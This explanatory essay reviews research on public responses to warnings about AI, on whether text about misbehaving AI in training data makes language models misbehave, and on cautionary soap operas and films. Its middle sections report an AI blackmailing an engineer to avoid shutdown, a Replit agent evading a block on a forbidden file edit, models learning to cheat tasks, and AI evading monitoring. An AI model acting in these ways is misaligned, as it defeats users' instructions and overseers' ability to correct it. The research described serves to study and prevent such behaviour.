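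Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children were also highly effective. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, it was the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

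This method can only rank messages against one another, so it doesn't show how many people any of them would persuade. The researchers' focus groups suggest that jobs may be a weaker theme than the ranking implies. People cared a great deal about their own jobs, but they rarely connected the risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The wording of a single message can also distort the result for a theme. One message about mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered its theme's average considerably. People chose the other mental-health messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of three messages on existential risk might have done better or worse.

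Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI. The first also fits poorly with their own results, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better even though they also remind people of death.

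Nobody seems to have repeated the test since Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, so we can only infer whether the ranking still holds. Polls that month found widespread concern about human survival, but this alone does not overturn the ranking, because existential risk came last even when around 60 per cent of people were already concerned about losing control of AI, according to Trippenbach and colleagues.

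There are better reasons to think the gap may have narrowed. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to dangers they can easily picture, and give the example of news stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The news that AI models had broken out of their testing environments gave people a real event to picture when they heard about losing control of AI. By that reasoning, messages about loss of control should now work better. The researchers also wrote in 2025 that prominent warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public, but Coxon's has since drawn a huge audience and a quick political response.

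People still worry about jobs and children, so those concerns may still come first. The claim that existential risk *cannot* engage the public now looks doubtful. To settle this, someone would have to show the same eighteen messages to a similar sample.

### Articles, reading packets and a lecture

Longer warnings have shifted people's views more clearly than single sentences. In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such risks, tested news articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50 people each. The items included a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI and a short explainer from Vox. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had more effect than articles.

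The study had no control group, and people answered the same questions immediately before and after, so some may have raised their estimates because they could see that they were meant to. The researchers also counted how many participants became more aware of the danger. They recorded "no effect" for anyone whose estimate fell as well as for anyone whose estimate stayed the same, so this count could not have revealed a backfire.

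An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 included a control group. In May 2024, the researchers gave American adults a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read an invented news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, while the control group read only the definition. The article on risks focused on jobs, health care, public safety and schools rather than on extinction. It suggested, for example, that students might no longer learn to write.

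On seven-point scales, people who read about the risks rated AI's expected effects on daily life 0.8 points worse than the control group did. They were about two-thirds of a point less supportive of developing AI and 0.2 points more supportive of regulation. The article on benefits had smaller effects in the opposite direction and did not affect support for regulation. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers removed people who spent less than thirty seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read.

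Readers of the article on risks also became more likely to say that science replaces old problems with new ones. The researchers asked this because they suspected that a warning about AI might affect opinions of science in general. Someone who writes about AI may not want to make readers more suspicious of vaccines, for example, and would miss this effect by asking them only about AI. In another experiment, about AI's effect on the environment, a negative message increased support for regulation, and it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

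Critics of AI hype often object to language that makes machines sound human, such as saying a model "thinks" or "decides". In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes how people see AI. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven- or eight-page packets of extracts from published articles about either chatbot-style language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the packets described the systems in human terms, and the other half gave the same information in mechanical terms. For example, the human version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the mechanical version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

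The wording made little or no difference to what people thought about losing control of AI, who is responsible for its mistakes or whether it will replace doctors. But in a German experiment with 862 people, those who read an article with machine-like wording trusted AI more than those who read one with human-like wording, which is the opposite of what critics of hype might expect.

Hou and colleagues also gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, to check that reading could change anyone's mind in a single session. These readers thought worse of AI's overall effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the results are if the packet had an effect than if it had none, was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society.

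The Doomsday packet clearly made readers gloomier about AI, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether it persuaded them that people might lose control of AI. This is one of the main things that experts who warn of catastrophe want the public to believe. Only 97 readers were left after exclusions, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

The most recent test was at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about thirteen minutes on the argument of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of anonymous surveys taken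 before and after the event. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both.

People chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, assuming companies went largely unhindered. Taking the midpoint of each range, the average rose from 50.5 per cent before the talk to 56.9 per cent after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. The audience was far from typical even before the talk. The median answer to a similar question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent.

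People who had heard less about the subject beforehand were more likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, seven raised theirs and one lowered theirs. Of the 10 who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Two people are too few to show that the talk backfired among experts, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence weak. A fall would not necessarily have been a reaction against the warning, either. Kestin objected, among other things, that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human values. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more receptive to points like this. If so, the experts were responding to a good argument on the other side.

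The rise among newcomers is clearer, but something other than the strength of the case may explain it. There was no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Forty people completed only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed. The researchers asked about familiarity only at the end, when people who had found the arguments easy to follow might have felt more expert than they had an hour earlier.

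### Did anyone ask what the message meant?

These studies found little sign of backfire, which is also rare in research on other subjects. They provide less evidence about misreading, because most researchers never asked participants what they thought the message was.

| Study | What it measured | Did it ask about meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues, Norwich cinemagoers | Concern, belief in extreme events, motivation to act | Yes, in an open question |
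| Reusswig and colleagues, German cinemagoers | Perceived probability of climate change, willingness to act | Yes, about the film's main message |
| Young and Carpenter, killer robots | Opinion of autonomous weapons | No, but it asked for reasons |
| Existential Risk Observatory, articles and videos | Estimated chance of extinction, likely causes of it | Partly, in open questions about changes of view |
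| Hoes and Gilardi, headlines | Capability, likelihood and impact of AI's harms and benefits | No |
| *Science Communication* experiment, invented articles | Expected effects of AI, support for AI and regulation, view of science | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, short messages | Which messages people found most and least compelling | No |
| Hou and colleagues, reading packets | Views on control, responsibility, jobs, safety testing and society | Only through a comprehension test |
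| Kestin and Soares, public event | Estimated risk, confidence, priority | No |

Without such a question, a misreading can look like a success. Two people might read a warning about the race to build AI and both raise their estimate of the danger from 3 to 4. One might conclude that every company should slow down, and the other that America must build AI before China does. If the warning's author wanted everyone to slow down, the second reader's conclusion is a boomerang interpretation, but both readers have the same score.

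Lowe and colleagues dealt with this by asking viewers, at the end of the questionnaire, to write down what message, if any, they had taken from the film. Patricia Kendall's interviewers had discovered the boomerang interpretations of Mr Biggott in much the same way.

A comprehension test is less useful, because a person can remember every fact in an article and still mistake its purpose. Hou and colleagues also used theirs to exclude anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine questions right, which removed 85 of 900 responses. This exclusion makes sense in a study of how wording affects people who have read a text carefully. But careless and confused readers are probably the most likely to misunderstand a warning, and they are part of its audience outside the laboratory.

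The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to explain social issues to the public, has shown that large surveys can ask open questions about AI too. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), it tested several definitions of AI and asked people to say in their own words what AI was, before and after. Some people at first described it as a sentient, autonomous being. *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that 21 per cent said their understanding had changed by the end. The two best definitions helped people to see that AI detects patterns in data, and made them less likely to dwell on the idea that it is conscious. The study tested definitions, not warnings, but the same method would show whether a person who reads about AI "escaping" imagines a program copying itself to another computer or a robot walking out of a building.

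The Existential Risk Observatory came closest to testing whether people take a warning about AI as a reason to join a race. Its researchers measured participants' support for military involvement in developing AI and found that it did not rise after the articles and videos, even though participants had become more worried about extinction.

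## Do AI models learn the wrong lesson from warnings about AI?

A warning about AI can influence AI systems as well as people, because companies train language models on collections of published text that include science fiction, news reports and safety research about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. Some researchers worry that a model trained on such text will behave the same way, because that is how the text describes an AI. In experiments, text about AI has changed how models behave, but text about AI behaving badly has had smaller and less consistent effects than text about AI behaving well, and later training can remove much of the difference.

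### How a story could shape a model

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this hypothesis in March 2025 and called it *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A model is *misaligned* if it does not pursue the aims people intend.

The hypothesis starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict how a text will continue. To predict stories and articles well, it has to learn how different kinds of character tend to behave, and the AI characters are often villains. Developers later instruct the model to answer as an AI assistant, so what it has learned about AI characters affects its answers. They also train it further, in *post-training*, to be helpful and harmless. If post-training doesn't cover some kind of situation, such as a threat to shut the model down, the model may act as an AI in a story would.

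Models can pick up a behaviour from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions a model that researchers trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports a similar effect at Anthropic, where Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude on invented documents about its own habits. A version trained on documents that described Claude as constantly cheating was more likely to cheat at a task than one trained on documents that described it as honest.

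A model that picks up bad behaviour from a warning is only loosely like a person who misreads one. Someone who takes *AI 2027* as a call to beat China has drawn a conclusion from it, and a founder who treats a dystopia as a plan wants what it describes. A model may correctly state that a story warns against deceitful machines and still act deceitfully, because training on the story made that behaviour more likely. The author's intention may hardly matter, since a story written to make readers admire a murderous robot might have the same effect as one written to condemn it.

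Something like this seems to have happened with Claude 4. According to Transformer, Anthropic reported that during training the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own safety research. Anthropic thought this was probably because it had published transcripts of that research, which ended up in the training data. It had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

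Turner notes that much of the misbehaviour researchers have found in models closely matches what earlier writers predicted. Those writers may have helped cause it, but they may also have been right, or researchers may mostly find what they look for. Turner said the first explanation was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

### A controlled test

To find out whether the writing causes the behaviour, researchers have to control the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this by training several models from scratch. The models were very small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, from 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text.

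The researchers trained one model on this text unaltered. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI. For the rest, they kept the text intact and added documents in which an AI faces a dangerous choice. In one set of documents the AI does the harmful thing, and in the other it behaves well, often after considering the harmful option. Other language models wrote these documents, almost 15 million in all, in forms ranging from research papers to film plots. In the main versions, the documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

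The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between a good action and a harmful one. They based many of these on warnings about AI. One comes from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor. The model must choose between giving the successor the developers' goals and secretly giving it the model's own. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 of the questions, and the added documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

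The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the harmful action. "At the end" means the researchers added the documents only in a short extra stage after midtraining.

| Text about AI in the training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% |
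| Nearly all removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The fall from 45 to 31 per cent when the researchers removed text about AI supports the hypothesis, but it does not show that removing warnings caused the fall. Their filter discarded any document that mentioned OpenAI or Skynet, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". These documents made up 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, and many were neutral. One was a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

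The ordinary model chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it showed no overall preference for harm. It also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers, which pushes the score of such a model towards 50 per cent. Part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models may therefore come from this position bias rather than from what they had learned about AI.

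When Tice and colleagues added documents about bad AI throughout training, the model's harmful choices rose only slightly on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. After post-training, that model chose the harmful action 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents at the end, harmful choices rose much more, and part of the increase remained after post-training.

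The documents about good AI had a larger effect, which spread to the textbook questions and mostly lasted through post-training. But when the researchers then trained the models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, whatever their earlier training. The researchers trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

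### Does later training swamp the effect?

Commercial developers use far more post-training than Tice and colleagues did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test on a model about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI, another on 230,000 about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then rewarded all three for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, but left out safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

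On the questions from the earlier study, the three copies finished in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On most tests of conversation, the copy trained on documents about good AI and the copy trained on documents about bad AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. When the copies had to carry out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one test, about difficult moral trade-offs, the copy trained on bad AI behaved better than the one trained on good AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more prominent, so that the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. If so, a story about a rogue machine could even help, provided the right training follows.

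The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects post-training to shape a model's behavior more than pretraining does. Its piece *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* observes that Claude does not behave much like the Terminator, but does seem to share Anthropic's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the internet care less about.

The team also thinks post-training can cause misalignment without the influence of any story. Its example is an AI agent from the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change. The team attributes such behaviour to training that rewards a model for completing tasks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*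 objected that an AI could pursue almost any goal better with more power, so better training text might hide the early signs of misalignment without removing the cause.

### *Teaching Claude Why*

Anthropic has reported better results from stories about well-behaved AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version of the test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair.

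The researchers concluded that post-training had left a gap, rather than accidentally rewarding blackmail. Almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test it was acting on its own. They think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued in the same style. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

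To change what the model expected of an AI, the researchers generated 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

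That mixture does not show how much the stories contributed. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In many of these stories, the AI character dealt with criticism or set boundaries in ordinary difficult conversations. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI had left out that kind of training, so the two companies' results do not necessarily conflict.

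Conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas worked even better than stories. Training on just 3 million tokens of them reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 to about 1 per cent. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very like the tests reduced it only to 15 per cent. The researchers think the advice worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour.

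The Ars Technica headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is stronger than the evidence supports. Kutasov and colleagues called science fiction the most likely source of Claude's expectations, but they did not remove it from the training data to see whether the blackmail stopped. Stories about good AI could have helped even if science fiction had not caused the problem. The main fault the researchers identified was in Anthropic's own safety training.

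Anthropic's researchers also do not know what made the stories work, and accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have done as well. Tice's research group complains in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that Anthropic did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the study. Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. They found that old novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, were much less effective than short documents about dangerous choices. They suspect that too much of a novel's text is plot and scenery.

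### Filtering, labelling and adding text

Developers could filter text about dangerous AI out of the training data, label it, or add other text to outweigh it. But a model trained without any mention of dangerous AI cannot help people prevent it. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that a filter would remove most of the information about whether an AI's action is good or bad. One of the researchers replied that they did not expect to recommend filtering, because they feared it would leave models much less able to help with safety research or advise policymakers on the risks.

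Filtering also added little once the training data included documents about good AI. It lowered harmful choices from 9 to 4 per cent before post-training, but afterwards the filtered model made slightly more of them than the unfiltered one, 16 per cent against 13. The case is stronger for removing only descriptions of how researchers test and monitor models. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, told Transformer that without this text a misaligned AI would have to work out for itself how to evade security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch.

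Developers could label stories about harmful AI and train the model not to imitate labelled text, while keeping the knowledge the stories contain. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a model with 120 billion parameters. They first taught it that AIs give harmful answers only in a special research setting, identified by an invented word. They then trained it on risky advice with that word present and tested it without the word. It gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained without the first step.

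The method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model. Instructions similar to those used in training also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the word. Telling the model during training that it was supposed to give harmful answers was simpler and better at preventing risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues labelled examples of bad advice, so their results don't show whether labelling science fiction would help.

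Adding text has the best results so far. It lets developers keep the warnings, though in Tice and colleagues' study it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

None of these remedies requires writers to stop warning people about AI. The AI Futures Project calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" of training text. The documents that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining totaled 5 billion tokens, about as much text as 40,000 novels, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of one more story. If a particular text turned out to be harmful, a company could leave it out of the training data and people could still read it, which they couldn't do if the writer had stayed silent.

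*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to be careful about publishing threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to share their other ideas openly. That advice might apply to a researcher who has found a new way for a model to cheat a safety test, but it hardly applies to a novelist writing about a rogue computer, since that threat is already familiar.

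## Which ways of telling a cautionary story have prevented misreading?

Soap-opera writers have worked harder on this problem than most novelists or satirists. Since the 1970s, producers in Latin America, Africa and Asia have made *entertainment-education*, drama meant to change a specific belief or behaviour as well as entertain. Researchers have tested some of these dramas in randomised trials and found effects on attitudes and behaviour. There is less evidence on misreading, because few of the trials asked audiences what they thought the story meant.

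### The mother in *Hum Log*

*Hum Log* ("We People"), India's first long-running television soap opera, ran for 156 episodes from July 1984 to December 1985, with an average audience of about 50 million. Its producers wanted to promote family planning and the status of women, and they intended the mother of the family, Bhagwanti, as a bad example. She always puts others first, and her drunken husband and her mother-in-law treat her badly. Viewers were supposed to see her suffering as an argument for equality.

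Many viewers admired Bhagwanti instead. Brown and Singhal report in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Messages Through the Popular Media* that 80 per cent of the women who watched chose her as a positive role model, and many men wrote in to say that India needed more women like her. Some of these men may have missed the point, but others may have understood it and disagreed, since many Indians at the time thought wives should be submissive.

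The 80 per cent figure is doubtful. Brown and Singhal took it from earlier work by Arvind Singhal and Everett Rogers. But Singhal and Rogers (2004), in *The Status of Entertainment-Education Worldwide*, mention only "some women viewers" who thought Bhagwanti was the character most worth copying. They call this response the "Archie Bunker effect" and say it usually involves a very small percentage of an audience.

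A 1987 survey does not settle the matter. *Pro-Social Observational Learning from Television Soap Opera Models* (Singhal, 1988) describes interviews with 1,170 adults in and around Delhi, Pune and Madras, about eighteen months after the last episode. Roughly half said they had learned good behaviour from Bhagwanti, but more than a third said the same of her drunkard husband. People can learn from a drunkard by resolving not to become one, and those who learned from Bhagwanti could likewise have resolved not to be like her.

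The producers had tried to make the lessons clear by ending each episode with an epilogue. In 60 to 90 seconds, the film actor Ashok Kumar summed up the story and suggested how viewers might apply it to their own lives. Singhal explains that people should remember a character's behaviour better if someone puts it into words. Some viewers still admired Bhagwanti. The epilogues may have reduced their number, but there is no way to tell because everyone saw the same broadcast.

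*Effects of a Prosocial Television Soap Opera in Promoting Women's Status* (Brown and Cody, 1991) found that people who watched more of *Hum Log* were more involved with its characters but no more aware of issues about women's status. Viewers who noticed the social message had stronger beliefs in family planning and women's freedom of choice, though they may have held those beliefs already. Brown and Cody thought the female characters were inconsistent role models because their behaviour sometimes ended badly for them. *Hum Log Story* (Singhal and Rogers, 1991) found that people who watched more were more supportive of equality for women, even after adjusting for background, but the effects were "all quite small".

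### Miguel Sabido's method

*Hum Log* was modelled on the work of Miguel Sabido, a writer and producer at the Mexican television company Televisa. Sabido had studied the success of *Simplemente María*, a 1969 Peruvian serial about a maid who takes literacy classes and grows rich by sewing. Wherever it aired, housewives reported that their maids wanted evenings off to attend classes. Singer's sewing machine sales rose so sharply that the company gave the leading actress a small gold machine.

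Sabido combined this formula with the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who had shown that people learn by watching others. Whether they then copy a behavior depends partly on whether they saw it rewarded or punished. In a Sabido serial, good characters do what the producers recommend and benefit, while bad characters do the opposite and suffer. Other characters, usually called transitional, start out undecided or on the wrong side, and the audience watches them make up their minds and sees what happens as a result.

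*Twende na Wakati* ("Let's Go with the Times"), a Tanzanian radio serial that began in 1993, is a clear example. Mkwaju, a truck driver, has girlfriends all along his route and catches HIV. His wife, Tunu, puts up with him at first but gradually becomes independent and starts a small business. A listener who is unsure what to do can identify with Tunu instead of having to choose between a wholly good character and a wholly bad one.

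Patricia Kendall and Katherine Wolf wanted the Mr Biggott cartoons to include a tolerant character, who would show what the author approves of. A wavering character is an improvement because he can start with the reader's own doubts, while a prejudiced reader may have little in common with a tolerant character.

Televisa reported that while its serial *Ven Conmigo* ("Come with Me") was on the air in 1975 and 1976, 839,943 people enrolled in adult literacy classes, nine times as many as in 1975. It also reported that during a later serial about family planning, 562,464 people visited clinics to start using contraception, a third more than in the previous year. But Televisa made the programmes itself, and there was no comparison group. The government was also running the clinics and a national family-planning programme, so the serials were only one possible cause.

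*Hum Log* tested Sabido's method only loosely. Its scriptwriter, Manohar Shyam Joshi, had never met Sabido, and the show aired twice a week instead of the five times Sabido thought necessary. Joshi also changed the plot to please the audience. When three viewers begged him to "have mercy" on a police inspector who had gone blind, he restored the character's sight. A writer who spares a bad character in this way removes the consequences meant to deter viewers.

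Bhagwanti is a harder case, because she does suffer for her submissiveness. Consequences make a story cautionary only if the audience sees them as the result of a bad choice, and viewers who think a good mother sacrifices herself for her family can take Bhagwanti's suffering as proof of her goodness. Brown and Singhal give a more extreme example, in which the missionary Don Richardson told the story of Jesus to the Sawi people of New Guinea. The Sawi took Judas for the hero because they admired men who could deceive and betray their friends.

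Producers can sometimes tell from ordinary conversation whether audiences have recognised a character as a bad example. Singhal and Rogers describe how the Jamaican radio drama *Naseberry Street* featured a womaniser called Scattershot, and Jamaicans began to tease men by saying, "Oh, you Scattershot you". The teasing may have been affectionate, but people evidently knew what was wrong with him.

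### Randomised trials of drama

The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Eliana La Ferrara and Victor Orozco ran one of the largest trials, with about 5,000 young adults in 80 urban and semi-urban areas of Nigeria (*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, 2019). In some areas, participants watched *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people, sex and HIV. In the others, they watched a drama without *Shuga*'s messages.

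Eight months later, the *Shuga* viewers were about twice as likely to have been tested for HIV, and the women were less likely to have a sexually transmitted infection. The series also had a subplot about domestic violence, and men who watched became less accepting of such violence. The HIV-related effects were stronger among viewers who said they were more involved in the story. Some audiences also learned what other young people thought about the issues, but this made no significant difference. The trial is strong evidence that a drama with a practical message can work, but it compared one whole series with another, so it can't show which features of *Shuga* mattered.

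Elizabeth Levy Paluck's Rwandan experiment, published in 2009, comes closer to showing what people take from a story. For a year, groups of Rwandans listened to one of two radio soap operas. Paluck paired similar communities and chose at random which one each would hear. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") was about two villages that fall into violence and characters who stand up to their leaders and make friends or marry across the divide. The other soap opera was about health.

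*Musekeweya* included explicit lessons about the causes of mass violence and how to prevent it. These had little effect on listeners' personal beliefs, but listeners did change their ideas of how people in their community behaved or should behave, for instance that they should speak up when they disagree or allow their children to marry outsiders. Their behaviour changed too. When each group had to decide at the end how to share a stereo and a set of tapes, groups that had heard the health programme tended to leave them with a local official, while the *Musekeweya* groups were more likely to argue about it and agree to manage them together.

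Paluck's listeners seem to have learned more from what the characters did than from what the programme taught about violence. This supports Sabido's emphasis on behaviour. But the listeners may have found a new custom easier to accept than a theory of genocide, especially since many had lived through a genocide.

Murrar and Brauer (2018), in *Entertainment-education effectively reduces prejudice*, tested a comedy without a bigot at its centre. They randomly assigned 193 white Americans to watch six episodes of either *Little Mosque on the Prairie*, a Canadian sitcom about likeable Muslims in a small town, or *Friends*, whose main characters are all white. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards various groups, and how much they liked them, from 0 to 100. They did so before and after watching, and 154 of them returned to do so again four to six weeks later. The *Little Mosque* group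 preferred white people to Arabs by 11 points before watching, 5 points afterwards and 6 points at the follow-up. In the *Friends* group, the gap was 13 points both before and after watching, and 12.5 at the follow-up.

However, *Little Mosque* viewers were no more willing to volunteer for an organisation that defends Arabs' civil rights, and no more likely to ask for information about such work. In a second experiment, a four-minute music video with likeable Muslims reduced prejudice more than imagining a friendly meeting with a Muslim or reading an article about how groups can change, both of which are established methods.

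*Little Mosque* is not built around an Archie Bunker figure, so viewers could dislike its characters but had no bad example to root for. This approach is little help to a writer warning about a danger, because a cautionary tale needs someone to do the wrong thing.

One possible way to prevent misreading is to get people to discuss the story afterwards. *Is It Better Not to Talk?* (Paluck, 2010) tested this in eastern Congo, where listeners throughout the region could hear a radio soap opera about conflict between communities. In randomly chosen areas, a talk show followed it and encouraged listeners to discuss the story and consider other people's points of view.

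The talk show did get people talking, but when Paluck compared 842 listeners after a year, those in the talk-show areas were less tolerant, thought more about their grievances and were less willing to help people they disliked. The results show that discussion can defeat a programme's purpose. They do not show that the soap opera did harm, or that the soap opera and talk show together were worse than nothing, because everyone in the study could hear the soap opera. Kendall and her colleagues suspected that conversation with a trained interviewer had helped men to understand Mr Biggott. The Congolese listeners, however, were talking to neighbours during a conflict in which many of them had suffered.

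### *Don't Be a Sucker*

None of these trials varied how plainly a story states its message. The best early evidence on this question comes from a study of *Don't Be a Sucker*, a US Army film from the Second World War that was later shown to civilians. In the film, Mike, a young American, listens to a street speaker who attacks Black people and foreigners. Mike nods along until the speaker attacks the Freemasons, a group Mike belongs to. A refugee professor then tells him how the Nazis turned Germans against one another, and how even Hans, a "pure" German who believed their promises, ended up in a nameless grave. Convinced, Mike tears up the speaker's pamphlet.

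*Don't Be a Sucker* (Cooper and Schneider, 1948) reports the American Jewish Committee's test of the film of the same name. The researchers randomly divided second-year students at a New York high school into two groups and showed the film to one. Four weeks later, all the students answered 100 questions on many subjects, with no mention of the film. After removing some students to make the groups more alike, the researchers compared 368 who had seen the film with 491 who had not.

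| Statement | Who answered | Agreed, had not seen the film | Agreed, had seen the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler improved conditions for "pure Germans" before the war | Protestants | 52% | 26% |
| The Nazis persecuted Catholics as much as Jews | Catholics | 61% | 72% |
| What happened in Germany could never happen in America | All students | 29% | 29% |
| Hardly anyone in America would listen to a man spreading race hate | Less prejudiced students | 19% | 29% |

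The film taught students about Germany but did not persuade them that America was in danger or reduce their prejudice against Black people or Jews. Students who accepted its lessons about the Nazis were as prejudiced as those who did not. The last row of the table shows a boomerang effect, since the film was meant to make people more wary of such speakers. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this result could be due to chance, but their interviews suggest an explanation. The American crowd in the film mostly ignores the speaker and drifts away, and several viewers took this as proof that Americans were too sensible to fall for him.

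Mike was a wavering character of the kind Sabido later used, but he failed with viewers. They thought him gullible because he believed the speaker and then, just as easily, the professor. Some complained that he never argued. They preferred a minor character, a German teacher who continues his lesson in front of armed Nazis. A wavering character apparently has to resist before he changes his mind, or the audience will decide that only a weak person would have been fooled.

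Hans had the opposite problem. Kurt Kreuger, a handsome actor popular with high-school girls, played him, and the character had a pretty wife and two small children. One girl reported that the audience "whistled at the pure German". Some viewers took Hans for a typical Nazi and thought better of Nazis as a result. Cooper and Schneider thought the audience should understand why he made his choice and realise that they might have done the same, without losing sight of the harm in it. They therefore did not recommend making him a monster.

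The researchers also classified ten of the film's messages by how explicit and how specific they were. On sensitive subjects, specific messages worked better than general ones. The film persuaded some students that Black people are not lazier than others, but it did not convince students that there are no master races, although it said so outright. Messages that the film only implied did not get through to students on the commercial course, whom the researchers treated as less intelligent than those on the academic course. But somewhat prejudiced academic students from American-born families did work out one implied message for themselves. After the film, 27 per cent of them thought native-born Americans should get jobs first, compared with 49 per cent without it.

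Ten messages are too few to establish a rule, and they differed in much more than wording. Cooper and Schneider suspected that a message on a sensitive subject would do best if it was both explicit and specific, but they could not check this because the film contained no such message.

### Signals of intent and stated morals

Satirists can state their intentions without writing a moral. Jon Stewart did so by stepping out of character, whereas Stephen Colbert stayed deadpan. LaMarre and her colleagues did not test whether this difference affected how viewers understood the two hosts.

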